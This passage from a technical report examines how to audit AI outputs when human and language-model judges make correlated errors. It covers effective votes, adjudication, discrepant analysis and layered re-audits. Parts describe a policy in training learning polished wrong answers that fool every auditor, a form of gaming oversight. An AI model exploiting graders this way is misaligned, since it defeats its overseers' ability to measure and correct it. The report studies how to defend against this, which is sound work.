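In the running example, a very large sample would show a pass rate of 0.65, a covariance of 0.135 and a three-way product of −0.02025. Dividing the three-way product by the covariance to the power 1.5 cancels J:

(1 − 2g)/√(g(1 − g)) = −0.408,

and only g = 0.60 satisfies this. It follows that J² = 0.135/0.24, so J is 0.75. The false-acceptance rate is 0.65 − 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.20, and the sensitivity is 0.95. Three fallible auditors have revealed both the truth about the policy and their own error rates.

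The verdicts would look the same if 40% of the outputs were correct and the auditors were usually wrong, so the developer has to assume that auditors are better than chance.

#### What shared errors do to the estimate

If the same wrong outputs fool all three auditors, the pass rate is still 0.65, but the covariance rises to 0.199 and the three-way product becomes −0.068. The same calculation then gives an estimate of 67.9% correct outputs and a specificity of 99.9%, which would mean the auditors almost never accept a wrong output. These estimates fit the votes perfectly, but the estimated share of correct outputs is further from the truth than a single auditor's pass rate. Because the model treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, shared mistakes raise the auditors' estimated accuracy.

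*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that two successors, MACE and GLAD, also assume independence given the truth. It cites a proof by Balasubramanian and co-authors that correlated errors can reverse which label is most likely to be right. The example contains such a reversal. Wrong outputs get unanimous verdicts, so any output on which the auditors disagree must be correct, even if two of the three fail it. Majority voting would fail that output, and so would a developer who knew the auditors' true error rates but assumed independence, because Bayes' rule would then give it only a 3% chance of being correct. The Dawid–Skene method happens to pass it, because its distorted estimates make one false acceptance look less likely than two false rejections.

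Unlike the Dawid–Skene model, GLAD gives each item its own difficulty. But *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that GLAD assumes false acceptances and false rejections are equally likely. Greater difficulty in GLAD also only lowers a competent auditor's accuracy towards chance, so the model cannot represent a polished wrong answer that most auditors accept.

### How many independent votes does a panel contain?

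A standard formula from survey research measures how much correlation weakens a panel. Record each auditor's errors as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and let φ be the average correlation between two auditors' error records. A panel of k auditors then has an effective number of votes of

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

This number is k when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical, and it cannot exceed 1/φ however large the panel is. In the running example with shared false acceptances, φ is 0.71 and three auditors amount to 1.2 votes. With the polished answers, φ is 0.33 and they amount to 1.8 votes, yet the majority's pass rate was further from the truth than a single auditor's. The formula describes how fast noise shrinks, so a number above 1 does not guarantee less bias.

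Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language-model judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tasks, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, came from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of these three tasks and counted the human majority's label as correct. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two model responses.

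Kohli simulated votes from each judge's confusion matrix to predict how nine independent judges would perform. On the ChaosNLI tasks, the simulation used separate matrices for easy, medium and hard items, so that shared difficulty would not count as shared error.

| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
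| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, although a developer would need correct answers to know which member that was. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. Five judges supplied 1.96 effective votes, and at the average correlation of 0.391, adding more judges could raise that to only about 2.6.

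Choosing judges from different developers helped little. On MNLI, the average correlation between judges from different developers was 0.389, compared with about 0.44 within the same family. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Removing a judge improved accuracy in six of nine cases.

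More complex ways of combining the votes did not solve the problem either. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the simple majority. Its best result, on AlphaNLI, closed 10.5% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy changed almost nothing. A method that used the measured correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

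#### From model panels to experts

Kohli estimates that human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. By the formula, this implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But the estimate comes from drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human labels and treating the annotators as interchangeable, not from observing panels of people. The human majority also defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct instead of as a shared error. Both features could make human annotators look more independent than they are.

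The model results do not transfer directly to experts either. Language models can err together because they learn from overlapping text, while experts in one field can err together because they share textbooks, professional habits and sometimes a marking guide. ChaosNLI also contains many ambiguous sentences on which ordinary annotators disagree, whereas an expert audit may concern a proof or a program with a definite answer. The nine-judge study shows that a varied panel can still make very similar errors, but it does not give a value of φ for experts.

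More direct evidence suggests that the correlation between auditors' errors can be well above zero. The flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified had got past three independent reviewers, and the training in Wen and colleagues' experiment misled most of the evaluators. Neither study reports the correlation itself.

### Independence after conditioning on features

Egami and Shin weaken the Dawid–Skene assumption. Their method uses three or more imperfect measurements, which need to be independent only among items with the same true value and the same observed features. For a text, these features could include its length, language and style, or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content).

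Suppose that correct answers also come in both polished and plain styles, and that auditors pass 95% of them in either style. If the developer doesn't record the style, the three-auditor calculation estimates that 67.5% of outputs are correct, when the true figure is 60%, and it estimates a specificity of 0.93. If the developer records the style, the assumption holds within each style. Auditors pass 95% of polished correct answers and 65% of polished wrong ones, and separate calculations for polished and plain answers together recover the true 60%.

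From the estimated rates, Egami and Shin compute a corrected label for each auditor:

M = (verdict − false-acceptance rate)/(sensitivity − false-acceptance rate),

where both rates depend on the item's features. This has the same form as the backward correction by Cai and colleagues, and it averages 1 for correct items and 0 for wrong ones. With three auditors, they combine the corrected labels as

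M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃.

For a correct item, the average is 3 − 2 = 1, and for a wrong item it is 0. The combination is less sensitive to mistakes in the estimated rates than a single M is. If the rates are wrong for only one auditor, the average is still exactly right.

Egami and Shin designed the method for regressions in social science, but a developer could use the combined label in place of y in the debiased reward. If the independence assumption held, the reward would then equal t on average, rather than the auditors' opinion. In the example, a polished wrong answer would earn 0 on average. If nobody had recorded the style, it would earn 0.75, more than the 0.65 with one auditor.

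#### Checking the assumption

With exactly three pass/fail auditors, the model's fit can't be tested, because seven unknowns can fit seven numbers perfectly. With four, the votes provide six extra constraints, and each further auditor adds more. A developer can then test whether the fitted model reproduces the observed voting patterns. Egami and Shin also suggest repeating the analysis with different subsets of at least three auditors, which should all give the same answer. They warn that passing such tests does not establish independence.

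The warning matters most when auditors share errors that make their verdicts unanimous. In the running example with shared false acceptances, adding a fourth auditor who is fooled by the same outputs would change the voting patterns very little. A developer would need four expert verdicts on each of tens of thousands of outputs to have a good chance of detecting the problem.

To design independence into the panel, Egami and Shin recommend choosing measurements that fail for different reasons, even if they are somewhat less accurate. They allow any correlation between errors within a group, such as several models from one developer, as long as there are at least three groups whose errors are independent of each other. Human annotators can form one of the groups if they do not see the other verdicts. If independence between the groups remains in serious doubt, Egami and Shin advise collecting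 reliable labels for a small sample. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, whose work they cite, allow any dependence between the votes and obtain a range for the share of correct items instead of a single number.

#### How it performed

Egami and Shin first tested the method on simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements. The true regression coefficient, 1.314, measured how the tone of the advertisements differed between Facebook and television. With the three best annotators, a majority vote missed this value by 0.186 on average, and its 95% intervals contained it in 1.8% of runs. Their method missed by 0.002, and its intervals contained the true value in 94.8% of runs. Even with 15 annotators, the majority vote's intervals still contained it in only 53.8% of runs. But the annotators' errors were simulated as independent, so the simulation tests the estimation procedure and not the assumption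 of independence.

A second test used real labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama-4 for whether each of 1,412 online complaints about officials in China accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. The regression related such accusations to whether the complaint was reported upwards. With expert labels on every complaint, the coefficient was −1.04. Estimates using one model's labels at a time ranged from −1.87 to −0.39. The new method gave −0.84 without any expert labels, while a debiased estimate with 500 expert labels gave −1.28.

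Across 500 resamples of the data, the new method's intervals contained the benchmark 86% of the time, short of the intended 95%. The single-model intervals contained it 15% to 57% of the time, and the debiased intervals 98%. The method was therefore useful even though its assumption probably held only roughly. However, expert labels defined the benchmark, so the test could not detect errors that the experts shared.

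### Allowing for correlation in the model

Another approach estimates the correlation along with the error rates. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025, revised 2026), studied repeated ratings by the same language model. Seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model rated each of 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, which gave 52,500 judgments to compare with human labels.

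On the 150 items of the easier half, ten ratings contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A latent-class model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set, typically by 0.31. Its 95% interval for the false-acceptance rate never contained the value computed from the human labels. As in the three-auditor example, this happens because correlated ratings are often unanimous, and the latent-class model treats unanimity as accuracy.

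Zhang and Martinez instead let each item have its own chance of passing. These chances follow a beta distribution, with one average for correct items and another for wrong items. One extra parameter, ρ, gives the correlation between two ratings of the same item. On the easier half, their intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the human-label value in 90% of the settings. On the harder half, they did so in 57%, mostly because some models passed wrong answers at least as often as correct ones.

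Estimating the extra parameter requires more ratings per item. With four ratings, two very different sets of parameter values can fit the data equally well. In one example by Zhang and Martinez, half of the items are correct, the false-acceptance rate is 15% and ρ is 0.5. The counts of passes would be exactly the same if 25% of the items were correct, the false-acceptance rate were 38% and ρ were 0.71. Five ratings resolve almost all such ambiguities in principle, but the method still fails when correlation is strong. In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and a total error rate of 0.25, the estimate was about 0.19 too low, even with many ratings per item.

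The same model could describe a panel of interchangeable experts, with at least five verdicts per output, but its results would depend heavily on the assumed shape. Unanimous passes include both correct outputs and wrong outputs that fool every expert, and the votes on them are identical. The model estimates the share of each by extrapolating from outputs with mixed votes, using the beta curve and a single ρ for both groups. In the polished example, the auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.42 on wrong outputs and zero on correct ones, so a single ρ fits them poorly.

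Verified labels only partly help. Zhang and Martinez revealed the human labels for 10% of the items, which reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct items from 0.122 to 0.027 where the model was better than chance. They chose the labelled items to match the overall share of correct ones, which exaggerates the gain. The labels did not make the remaining items easier to classify. A training reward has to score each output, and a better estimate of the average does not identify which of the policy's answers were wrong.

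### Outputs that fool everyone alike

Neither method has been tested on a policy in training. Egami and Shin used advertisements and complaints whose writers had no reason to exploit the annotators' weaknesses, and Zhang and Martinez used a fixed benchmark. A policy that learns from a panel's verdicts changes the quantities the methods depend on.

Feature conditioning could withstand some of this pressure. If the policy exploits length or polish, the developer can measure these features, and the method will adjust the auditors' error rates accordingly. But it also requires that auditors can still tell correct from wrong outputs among those with the same features. Suppose that training makes polished wrong answers so convincing that auditors pass 90% of them, against 95% of polished correct ones. The difference between the rates falls to 0.05, and a single fail verdict gives a corrected label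 of

(0 − 0.90)/0.05 = −18.

At an audit probability of 0.05, the debiased reward for that answer is about −360 or lower. When correct and wrong outputs pass at equal rates, the corrected label is undefined, and adding auditors with the same weakness cannot restore it. The beta model fails at the same point because it also requires correct outputs to pass more often than wrong ones.

The policy may also find a weakness that no recorded feature captures. An embedding might contain a trace of it, but the method has to learn from the votes how that trace relates to the auditors' errors. It can't do so if the votes on misleading outputs are as unanimous as the votes on correct ones.

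This makes the auditors' methods more important than their number. An expert who reads a program and an expert who runs it on hidden tests are unlikely to be fooled by the same trick. But a panel with only one tester can lose this advantage. Suppose two auditors read the code and always give the same verdict, with the error rates of the running example, while a third tests the code and is always right. The readers always outvote the tester when they disagree with it, so majority voting gives a pass rate of 65%. The Dawid–Skene method also gives 65%, and it estimates that the readers are never wrong and that the tester is wrong on 11% of the outputs.

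## Does adjudicating disagreements improve the labels?

When two readers outvote a tester who is right, the panel discards its most useful verdict. A developer can instead use adjudication, a further review that settles a case on which two earlier verdicts differ. This takes less work than reviewing every case again, because most verdicts agree.

### Common designs

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, describe two alternatives to a majority vote that are used in medicine. In one, two or more graders work separately and another, usually more senior, decides the cases they disagree on. In the other, three or more graders work separately and then discuss their disagreements until they all agree.

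Developers who use a cheap judge can also have a senior reviewer recheck only the audited outputs on which the expert and the judge disagree, since the judge has already scored every output. In the running example, that is one in four audited outputs.

Studies differ widely in what they let the reviewer see. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people re-examined test items on which automated judges disagreed with the published label. They could use reference works, calculators and code, but not language-model assistants or the published labels. For *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, annotators returned to the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, read its label and reasons, and said whether the label was acceptable. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) showed its two adjudicators the most: the dataset's label, the predictions of two language models, and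 each other's annotations. If they could not agree, a majority of five votes decided the label, and two of those votes came from the models under test.

### What a perfect adjudicator misses

In the running example, the expert wrongly passes 8% of all outputs and wrongly fails 3%. Suppose that the judge also passes 7 of those 8 points, and that it disagrees with the expert on 2.7 of the 3. Together with the earlier figures, this fixes the whole table:

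| Verdicts | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Reopened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 52.0% | 7.0% | No |
| Expert passes, judge fails | 5.0% | 1.0% | Yes |
| Expert fails, judge passes | 2.7% | 16.3% | Yes |
| Both fail | 0.3% | 15.7% | No |

An adjudicator who never errs reviews the two middle rows, fails the 1.0% that the expert wrongly passed, and passes the 2.7% that the expert wrongly failed. The pass rate rises from 65% to 66.7% (65 − 1.0 + 2.7), moving further from the true 60%.

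This happens because the judge is lenient. It passes most correct outputs, so nearly all of the expert's false rejections become disagreements. It also passes most of the wrong outputs that the expert passes, so nobody reviews those. A strict judge could have the opposite effect, exposing false acceptances and hiding false rejections. Even this lenient judge would have helped a little if its mistakes had been independent of the expert's, since the pass rate would then have been 64.4%.

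In the plain debiased reward, the judge's score cancels on average. Adjudication makes the average reward depend on the judge, because the judge's verdicts determine which of the expert's mistakes remain.

Adjudicating disagreements reduces mistakes in individual labels from 11% of outputs to 7.3% and raises J from 0.75 to 0.82, so training receives a stronger signal. But the remaining false acceptances are outputs that both the expert and the judge wrongly accept. On these, the label equals the judge's score, so the policy gets full reward whether or not an audit takes place.

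As a rough calculation, suppose each output always gets the same verdicts and the penalty for moving away from the starting model still has strength β = 0.5. On a prompt with the proportions in the table, the best policy then multiplies the weight of each passed output by e² ≈ 7.4 relative to the failed ones. It answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 82% after training on the expert's labels alone and 92% after training on accurate labels. Its adjudicated pass rate is 94%, so the error in the estimate has grown from 6.7 points to 9.8. Disagreements have fallen from 25% of outputs to 14%, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign that the labels are improving.

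Real adjudicators also make mistakes, and they reduce labeling errors only if they are right more often than the expert on the disputed outputs. The expert is already right on 21.3 of the 25 points of disagreement, or 85%. A second expert with the same error rates, who errs independently of both earlier verdicts, would be right on slightly under 85% of the disputed outputs. Using this second expert as the tie-breaker would leave mistaken labels at about 11% and raise the pass rate to 69.8%.

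### Discrepant analysis

Medical researchers argued over the same flaw in the 1990s, when laboratories were evaluating new DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. As Green, Black and Johnson (1998) explain in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, a new test may be more sensitive than the reference test and so detect many infections that the reference test misses. Counting these as the new test's mistakes would be unfair, so laboratories retested the specimens on which the two tests disagreed and revised the results, a practice known as discrepant analysis.

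Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the practice overestimates both sensitivity and specificity, even if a perfect test settles the disagreements. Its defenders replied that its estimates of specificity were typically less biased than those based on culture (growing the organism from the specimen). Hadgu's *Discrepant analysis* (1999) rejected this with an example from the published literature. It also objected on principle that a new test should not help determine who has the disease, as it does in discrepant analysis when its result decides which specimens are retested.

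Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, take a position between the two. They agree that discrepant analysis does not reliably remove the bias, but point out that either the original or the revised estimate may be closer to the truth, depending on which cases the reference test gets wrong. In the running example, the result also depends on how the judge's errors overlap with the expert's.

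The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003) calls discrepant resolution, which rechecks only the cases where two tests disagree, "just a more complicated wrong solution". In its example, a new test and an imperfect standard agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong on 7 of the 211. A perfect test then settles the other nine cases, eight of them in favour of the new test. After this revision, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 diseased patients, or 98%, but it actually detects 44 of 51, or 86%.

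The draft also points out that settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement. Only disagreements get a second look, so adjudication can raise measured agreement but never lower it. In the running example, the judge agrees with the expert on 75% of outputs. Tossing a coin for each disputed output would raise the judge's apparent accuracy to 87.5%, while mistaken labels would rise from 11% to almost 20%. Even with a perfect adjudicator, the judge's apparent accuracy would be 78.7%, above its true accuracy of 71.4%.

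Medical researchers still follow this practice. A 2026 study, *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, reports that agreement on positive results rose to 95.3% after the discrepant results were tested further, although 34 of the 62 discrepancies remained unresolved. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers ran a third test on 86 disagreements, and it matched the new system's result in 55. However, they did not reclassify any results, partly because they had retested only the disagreements.

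The same issue affects the validation of language-model judges. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented code, researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output. They then re-examined the responses where they disagreed with the judge and reported 94% agreement with the revised labels. Because the review covered only disagreements, it could only raise the agreement or leave it unchanged. For one finer category, they labelled 30 responses blind and matched the judge on 29. That result does not have this problem, but the sample is small.

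### Why blinding matters

An adjudicator who sees the judge's verdict and reasons may adopt its mistakes. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 21.3 of the 25 points of disagreement. Suppose an otherwise perfect adjudicator accepts the judge's wrong verdict on a fifth of those 21.3 points. This adds 4.3 points of mistakes to the 7.3 that nobody reopens, so 11.6% of labels are wrong, more than without adjudication. Adjudication breaks even when the adjudicator accepts about 17% of the judge's wrong verdicts.

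In the *DyMT-ESB* review, annotators accepted the judge's label in many of the disputed cases after reading its reasons. This could happen whether the reasons were good or merely persuasive, and *DyMT-ESB* warns against treating their acceptance as independent agreement.

Even when the earlier verdicts are hidden, a reviewer who receives only disputed outputs knows that somebody has failed each of them. In the example, only 31% of disputed outputs are correct, compared with 60% of all outputs, so a reviewer who learns this may become stricter. Mixing in some outputs on which the earlier verdicts agreed makes the disputed ones harder to recognise.

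Blinding can also lead an adjudicator to pass an output with a real defect that an earlier reviewer found and explained. A sensible compromise is for the adjudicator to record a verdict, read the earlier reasons, and then record a second verdict. If the developer keeps both, it can count how often adjudicators change their minds and which reviewer they then side with.

Even a blind adjudicator may share one side's weaknesses. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens*, a 2017 meta-analysis, discusses laboratories that checked a new DNA-amplification test with other DNA-amplification tests, which could be expected to agree with it. They generally did when the new test had found a pathogen that the standard methods had missed. When only the standard methods had found one, the checks more often supported the standard methods.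 A language model that adjudicates between an expert and another language model might be similarly partial.

### Evidence from eye specialists

Krause and colleagues tested adjudication by experts in detail. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, on a five-point scale from none to the most severe form. They then reviewed every photograph on which their grades differed, partly in live discussion, until they reached a consensus. Of all 1,958 photographs, 1,813 were clear enough to grade for this damage.

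The consensus differed from the specialists' earlier majority grade on 113 photographs. It was more severe on 97 of them and less severe on 16. The table shows how well the separate grades had detected moderate or worse disease, taking the consensus as correct. The three ophthalmologists were a different group and took no part in the discussions.

| Grades before discussion | Sensitivity | Specificity |
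|---|---|---|
| Single retina specialists | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Single ophthalmologists | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

According to the consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The specialists' majority had missed 25 of them, grading 22 of those as entirely healthy. The panel reopened only disputed photographs, so at least one specialist must have given a different grade each time. Discussion let that person point to a lesion the others had overlooked, whereas a vote would have discarded the observation. When the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus, the most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, followed by dust and lens marks that resembled disease.

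Discussion also made the standard more precise. The specialists found that the written definitions did not settle some borderline cases, and many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on narrower definitions. For a related condition, some of them had been applying a different distance rule when they graded alone. This kind of adjudication partly defines the true reward t in the debiased reward.

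These figures probably overstate how close the consensus is to the truth. The same three specialists produced both the separate grades and the consensus, so a lesion that all of them missed counts as healthy in both. The separate group of ophthalmologists provides a more independent comparison, but they looked at the same photographs, so they would also miss any sign that the camera did not capture.

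The adjudicated grades were useful for measuring progress because they had fewer errors than the specialists' majority grades and showed a larger improvement between models. Krause and colleagues compared an earlier grading model with their improved one by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased photograph above a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.986 when measured against the majority grades, and from 0.942 to 0.986 when measured against the adjudicated consensus.

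The researchers used 3,737 other adjudicated photographs to choose the model's settings, and trained it on about 1.7 million photographs without adjudicated grades. A small amount of careful labelling can therefore help in choosing between models. The study does not establish that training on adjudicated labels helps, and the researchers left that question for future work. Also, no one in the study had a reason to produce photographs that would mislead the panel.

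### Reviewing some of the agreements

The remedy is to have the adjudicator also review a random sample of the outputs on which the earlier verdicts agree, and to weight the results to account for each output's known chance of selection. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes this design as one way to obtain valid estimates, and warns that the usual formulas are wrong for it.

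Suppose the expert has audited 2,000 outputs in the running example. The adjudicator reviews all 500 disagreements and a random tenth of the 1,500 agreements. Of these 150, about 118 are outputs that both the expert and the judge passed, and on average 14 of the 118 turn out to be wrong. Each represents ten outputs, so the estimate is 140 shared false acceptances, or 7% of the total. The outputs that both had failed yield a similar estimate of 0.3% for shared false rejections. The corrected pass rate is then

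66.7 − 7.0 + 0.3 = 60%.

Reviewing only a sample of the agreements takes 650 reviews instead of 2,000, but it adds an uncertainty of 3 to 4 points either way because each reviewed agreement represents many others. Most of that uncertainty comes from the outputs that both passed, so a developer could review a larger share of those and a smaller share of the ones that both failed, with a different weight for each group.

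Hawkins and colleagues work out the same idea for the sensitivity of a medical test, with standard errors. In their invented example, they run a new test and an imperfect reference test on 3,000 specimens, and the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 90%. They then apply a perfect test to 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results and weight each group by its size, which raises the estimate to 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Retesting all the disagreements and nothing else would have given 98.6%. They calculate that comparing the new test directly with the perfect one would have taken about 1,450 perfect tests to reach the same precision, instead of 800. However, the FDA warned in a 2003 draft that the required sample can be so large that testing everything is simpler.

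Two recent studies of language-model judges had people review a sample of the cases where the judges agreed, as well as the disagreements. In one, *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two judges assessed whether AI tutors gave in to students' mistaken beliefs. The researchers reviewed all 530 disagreements and 100 randomly chosen agreements. In 10 of those 100, they found that the tutor had given in although both judges had passed the reply. Their verdicts replaced the judges' labels only in the cases they reviewed. Taken at face value, the sample implies that review would also change roughly 5% to 18% of the remaining agreements, which kept their original labels.

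In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, reviewers checked 163 items where at least one of two judges disagreed with the published label, and a control sample of 20 where both judges agreed with it. Twenty items are too few to rule out many errors shared by the judges and the published labels. Even if the reviewers had confirmed all 20 labels, an error rate of up to 14% among such items would still be plausible. The study replaces labels only on the reviewed items and fairly describes the resulting accuracy as a sensitivity analysis rather than a new accuracy.

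Checking a random sample of agreements can reveal mistakes that the expert and the judge share, but only if the adjudicator recognises them. An adjudicator fooled by the same 7% of outputs would confirm those wrong labels, and the corrected pass rate would be 67%.

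## Can a second layer of audits correct the first?

A layered audit sends a random sample of all the expert's labels to a more reliable reviewer. The sample includes labels the judge agreed with, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss the mistakes that the expert and the judge share. The developer can then use the reviewer's labels to measure the expert's average error, just as the debiased reward uses the expert's labels to measure the judge's.

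### The layered reward

Let B be 1 if an audited output also goes to the reviewer and 0 if it does not. Let q be the known chance of that second check, and z the reviewer's label. The layered reward adds one term to the debiased reward:

reward = f + (A/p)(y − f) + (A·B/(p·q))(z − y).

An output has to win both lotteries to reach the reviewer, which happens with probability p × q, so A·B/(p·q) averages 1. The average reward is therefore

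f + (y − f) + (z − y) = z.

The expert's label cancels out, as the judge's score did before. The remaining bias is the average of z − t, the reviewer's own error.

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.2, a wrong answer that both the judge and the expert would pass gets a reward of 1 if nobody audits it or only the expert does. One time in a hundred, it also reaches the reviewer, who fails it, and the reward is 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99. The average is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, the correct reward for a wrong answer.

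The labels the reviewer checks must be chosen at random, as in the first lottery. The expert must not know in advance which labels will be checked, since extra care on those would make the rest look more accurate than they are. The reviewer must also determine z without relying on y.

### Five hundred audits and a hundred re-audits

In the running example, 60% of outputs are correct and the expert passes 65%. Suppose the reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95. The reviewer would pass 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 60.8% of outputs, so the bias would fall from 5 percentage points to 0.8.

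The estimate is now the sum of three averages: f over the 10,000 outputs that only the judge scored, y − f over the 500 audits, and z − y over the 100 re-audits. The width of its confidence interval depends on how often the labels differ. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judge's and the expert's given the truth, and the judge's and expert's mistakes overlap as in the adjudication example, the reviewer disagrees with the expert on 13.3% of outputs and with the judge on 29.3%. The last row of the table replaces the re-audits with more expert audits, assuming that one review costs as much as five audits.

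| Scheme | Typical 95% interval | Chance that it contains 60% | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 audits | 65.0% ± 4.3 points | 38% | 5.5 points |
| 500 audits, 100 re-audited | 60.8% ± 7.8 points | 95% | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 audits | 65.0% ± 3.1 points | 12% | 5.2 points |

The layered interval is almost twice as wide, but it contains the true value roughly as often as it should. With fewer than about 50 re-audits, the added noise would outweigh the bias removed, so the developer would get a smaller typical error from the expert's labels alone.

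A second layer of audits makes training rewards noisier. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.2, the variance that the lotteries add to a single reward rises from about 4.8 to about 16, and every label the reviewer overturns moves a reward by 100. The signal also gets stronger, because J is 0.93 for the reviewer and 0.75 for the expert. Together, these changes mean the policy would need a little over twice as many samples for the same signal-to-noise ratio. The second layer is not worth the extra samples if the expert's mistakes depend only on correctness, since such mistakes do not change the gradient's direction. It can be worth them if the expert favours polished answers, because more samples cannot cancel that error.

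### Dividing a budget between the layers

Suppose an expert audit costs c and a re-audit costs k. With n audits, m of them re-audited, and plentiful judge scores, the variance of the layered estimate is

V/n + W/m,

where W is the variance of z − y and V is the variance of z − f minus W. For pass/fail labels, each of these variances is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average difference. In the example V is 0.132 and W is 0.131.

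One more audit reduces the variance by about V/n² and costs c. One more re-audit reduces it by about W/m² and costs k. The budget is well divided when both purchases give the same reduction per unit of money, which happens when

m/n = √(W·c/(V·k)).

V and W are nearly equal here, so the best share to re-audit is about √(c/k). A share of one in five is best only if the reviewer costs 25 times as much as the expert. The table compares the best split with a scheme that drops the expert and sends outputs straight to the reviewer. Each row's budget would pay for 500 audits and 100 re-audits at that row's prices.

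| Cost of a review, in audits | Best split | Interval with best split | Interval with reviewer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 301 audits, 150 re-audited | ± 7.1 points | ± 6.8 points |
| 10 | 361 audits, 114 re-audited | ± 7.7 points | ± 8.2 points |
| 25 | 501 audits, 100 re-audited | ± 7.8 points | ± 9.2 points |

So the expert is worth including only if the reviewer costs more than about six times as much as the expert. If V is zero or negative, the expert's labels are no closer to the reviewer's than the judge's scores are, and the expert's audits are not worth paying for at any price.

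The re-audit probability can also vary between outputs. As with ordinary audits, it should be proportional to the root-mean-square error being corrected. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the best probability is also inversely proportional to the square root of the label's price. In the example, the reviewer would overturn about 18% of the expert's labels where the judge disagrees with the expert, 13% where both pass the output and 7% where both fail it. The square roots of these rates differ much less than the rates do, so the developer should re-audit disputed outputs only about 1.2 times as often as outputs that both passed.

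For schemes with more sources at different costs, *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) turns the allocation into a standard optimisation problem that existing software can solve. In its experiments, the best plan shifted from cheap proxies to expensive, accurate ones as the budget grew. All these rules minimise variance around the top label, so they do not account for bias in that label.

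### Double sampling

Statisticians worked on this design, called double sampling, long before language models. An inspector classifies a large sample with a cheap, error-prone method, then applies an expensive, accurate method to a random part of it. Johnson and Kotz (1986), in *Estimation from Binomial Data with Classifiers of Known and Unknown Imperfections*, extended earlier double-sampling results by Hochberg and Tenenbein, estimating both the share of items in a category and the cheap method's error rates.

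Accountants face the same problem, except that people do both the first tests and the retests. Barnett, Haworth and Smith (2001) studied the case of the UK's National Audit Office, which may receive a client's own tests of a large sample of transactions and retest some of them, in *A two-phase sampling scheme with applications to auditing*. They found a fairly simple best estimate for the share of transactions in error, but no method was best in all conditions for estimating the amount of money in error. A developer whose experts give graded scores should likewise expect that no way of weighting the layers will be best in all conditions, although the layered reward stays unbiased for z on any scale.

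Raats and Moors (2000), in *Double Checking for Two Error Types*, let the auditor both miss real errors and object to correct records. A second auditor, whom they assume to be infallible, checks a subsample. Raats, Moors and van der Genugten, in *A Mixed Model for Double Checking Fallible Auditors*, keep the infallible second auditor and also model the sizes of the errors. *A General Model for Repeated Audit Controls Using Monotone Subsampling* allows any number of successive auditors, each checking fewer items than the one before. The mathematics extends easily to more layers, but real reviewers may not meet its assumptions, and one large public programme has tested whether they do.

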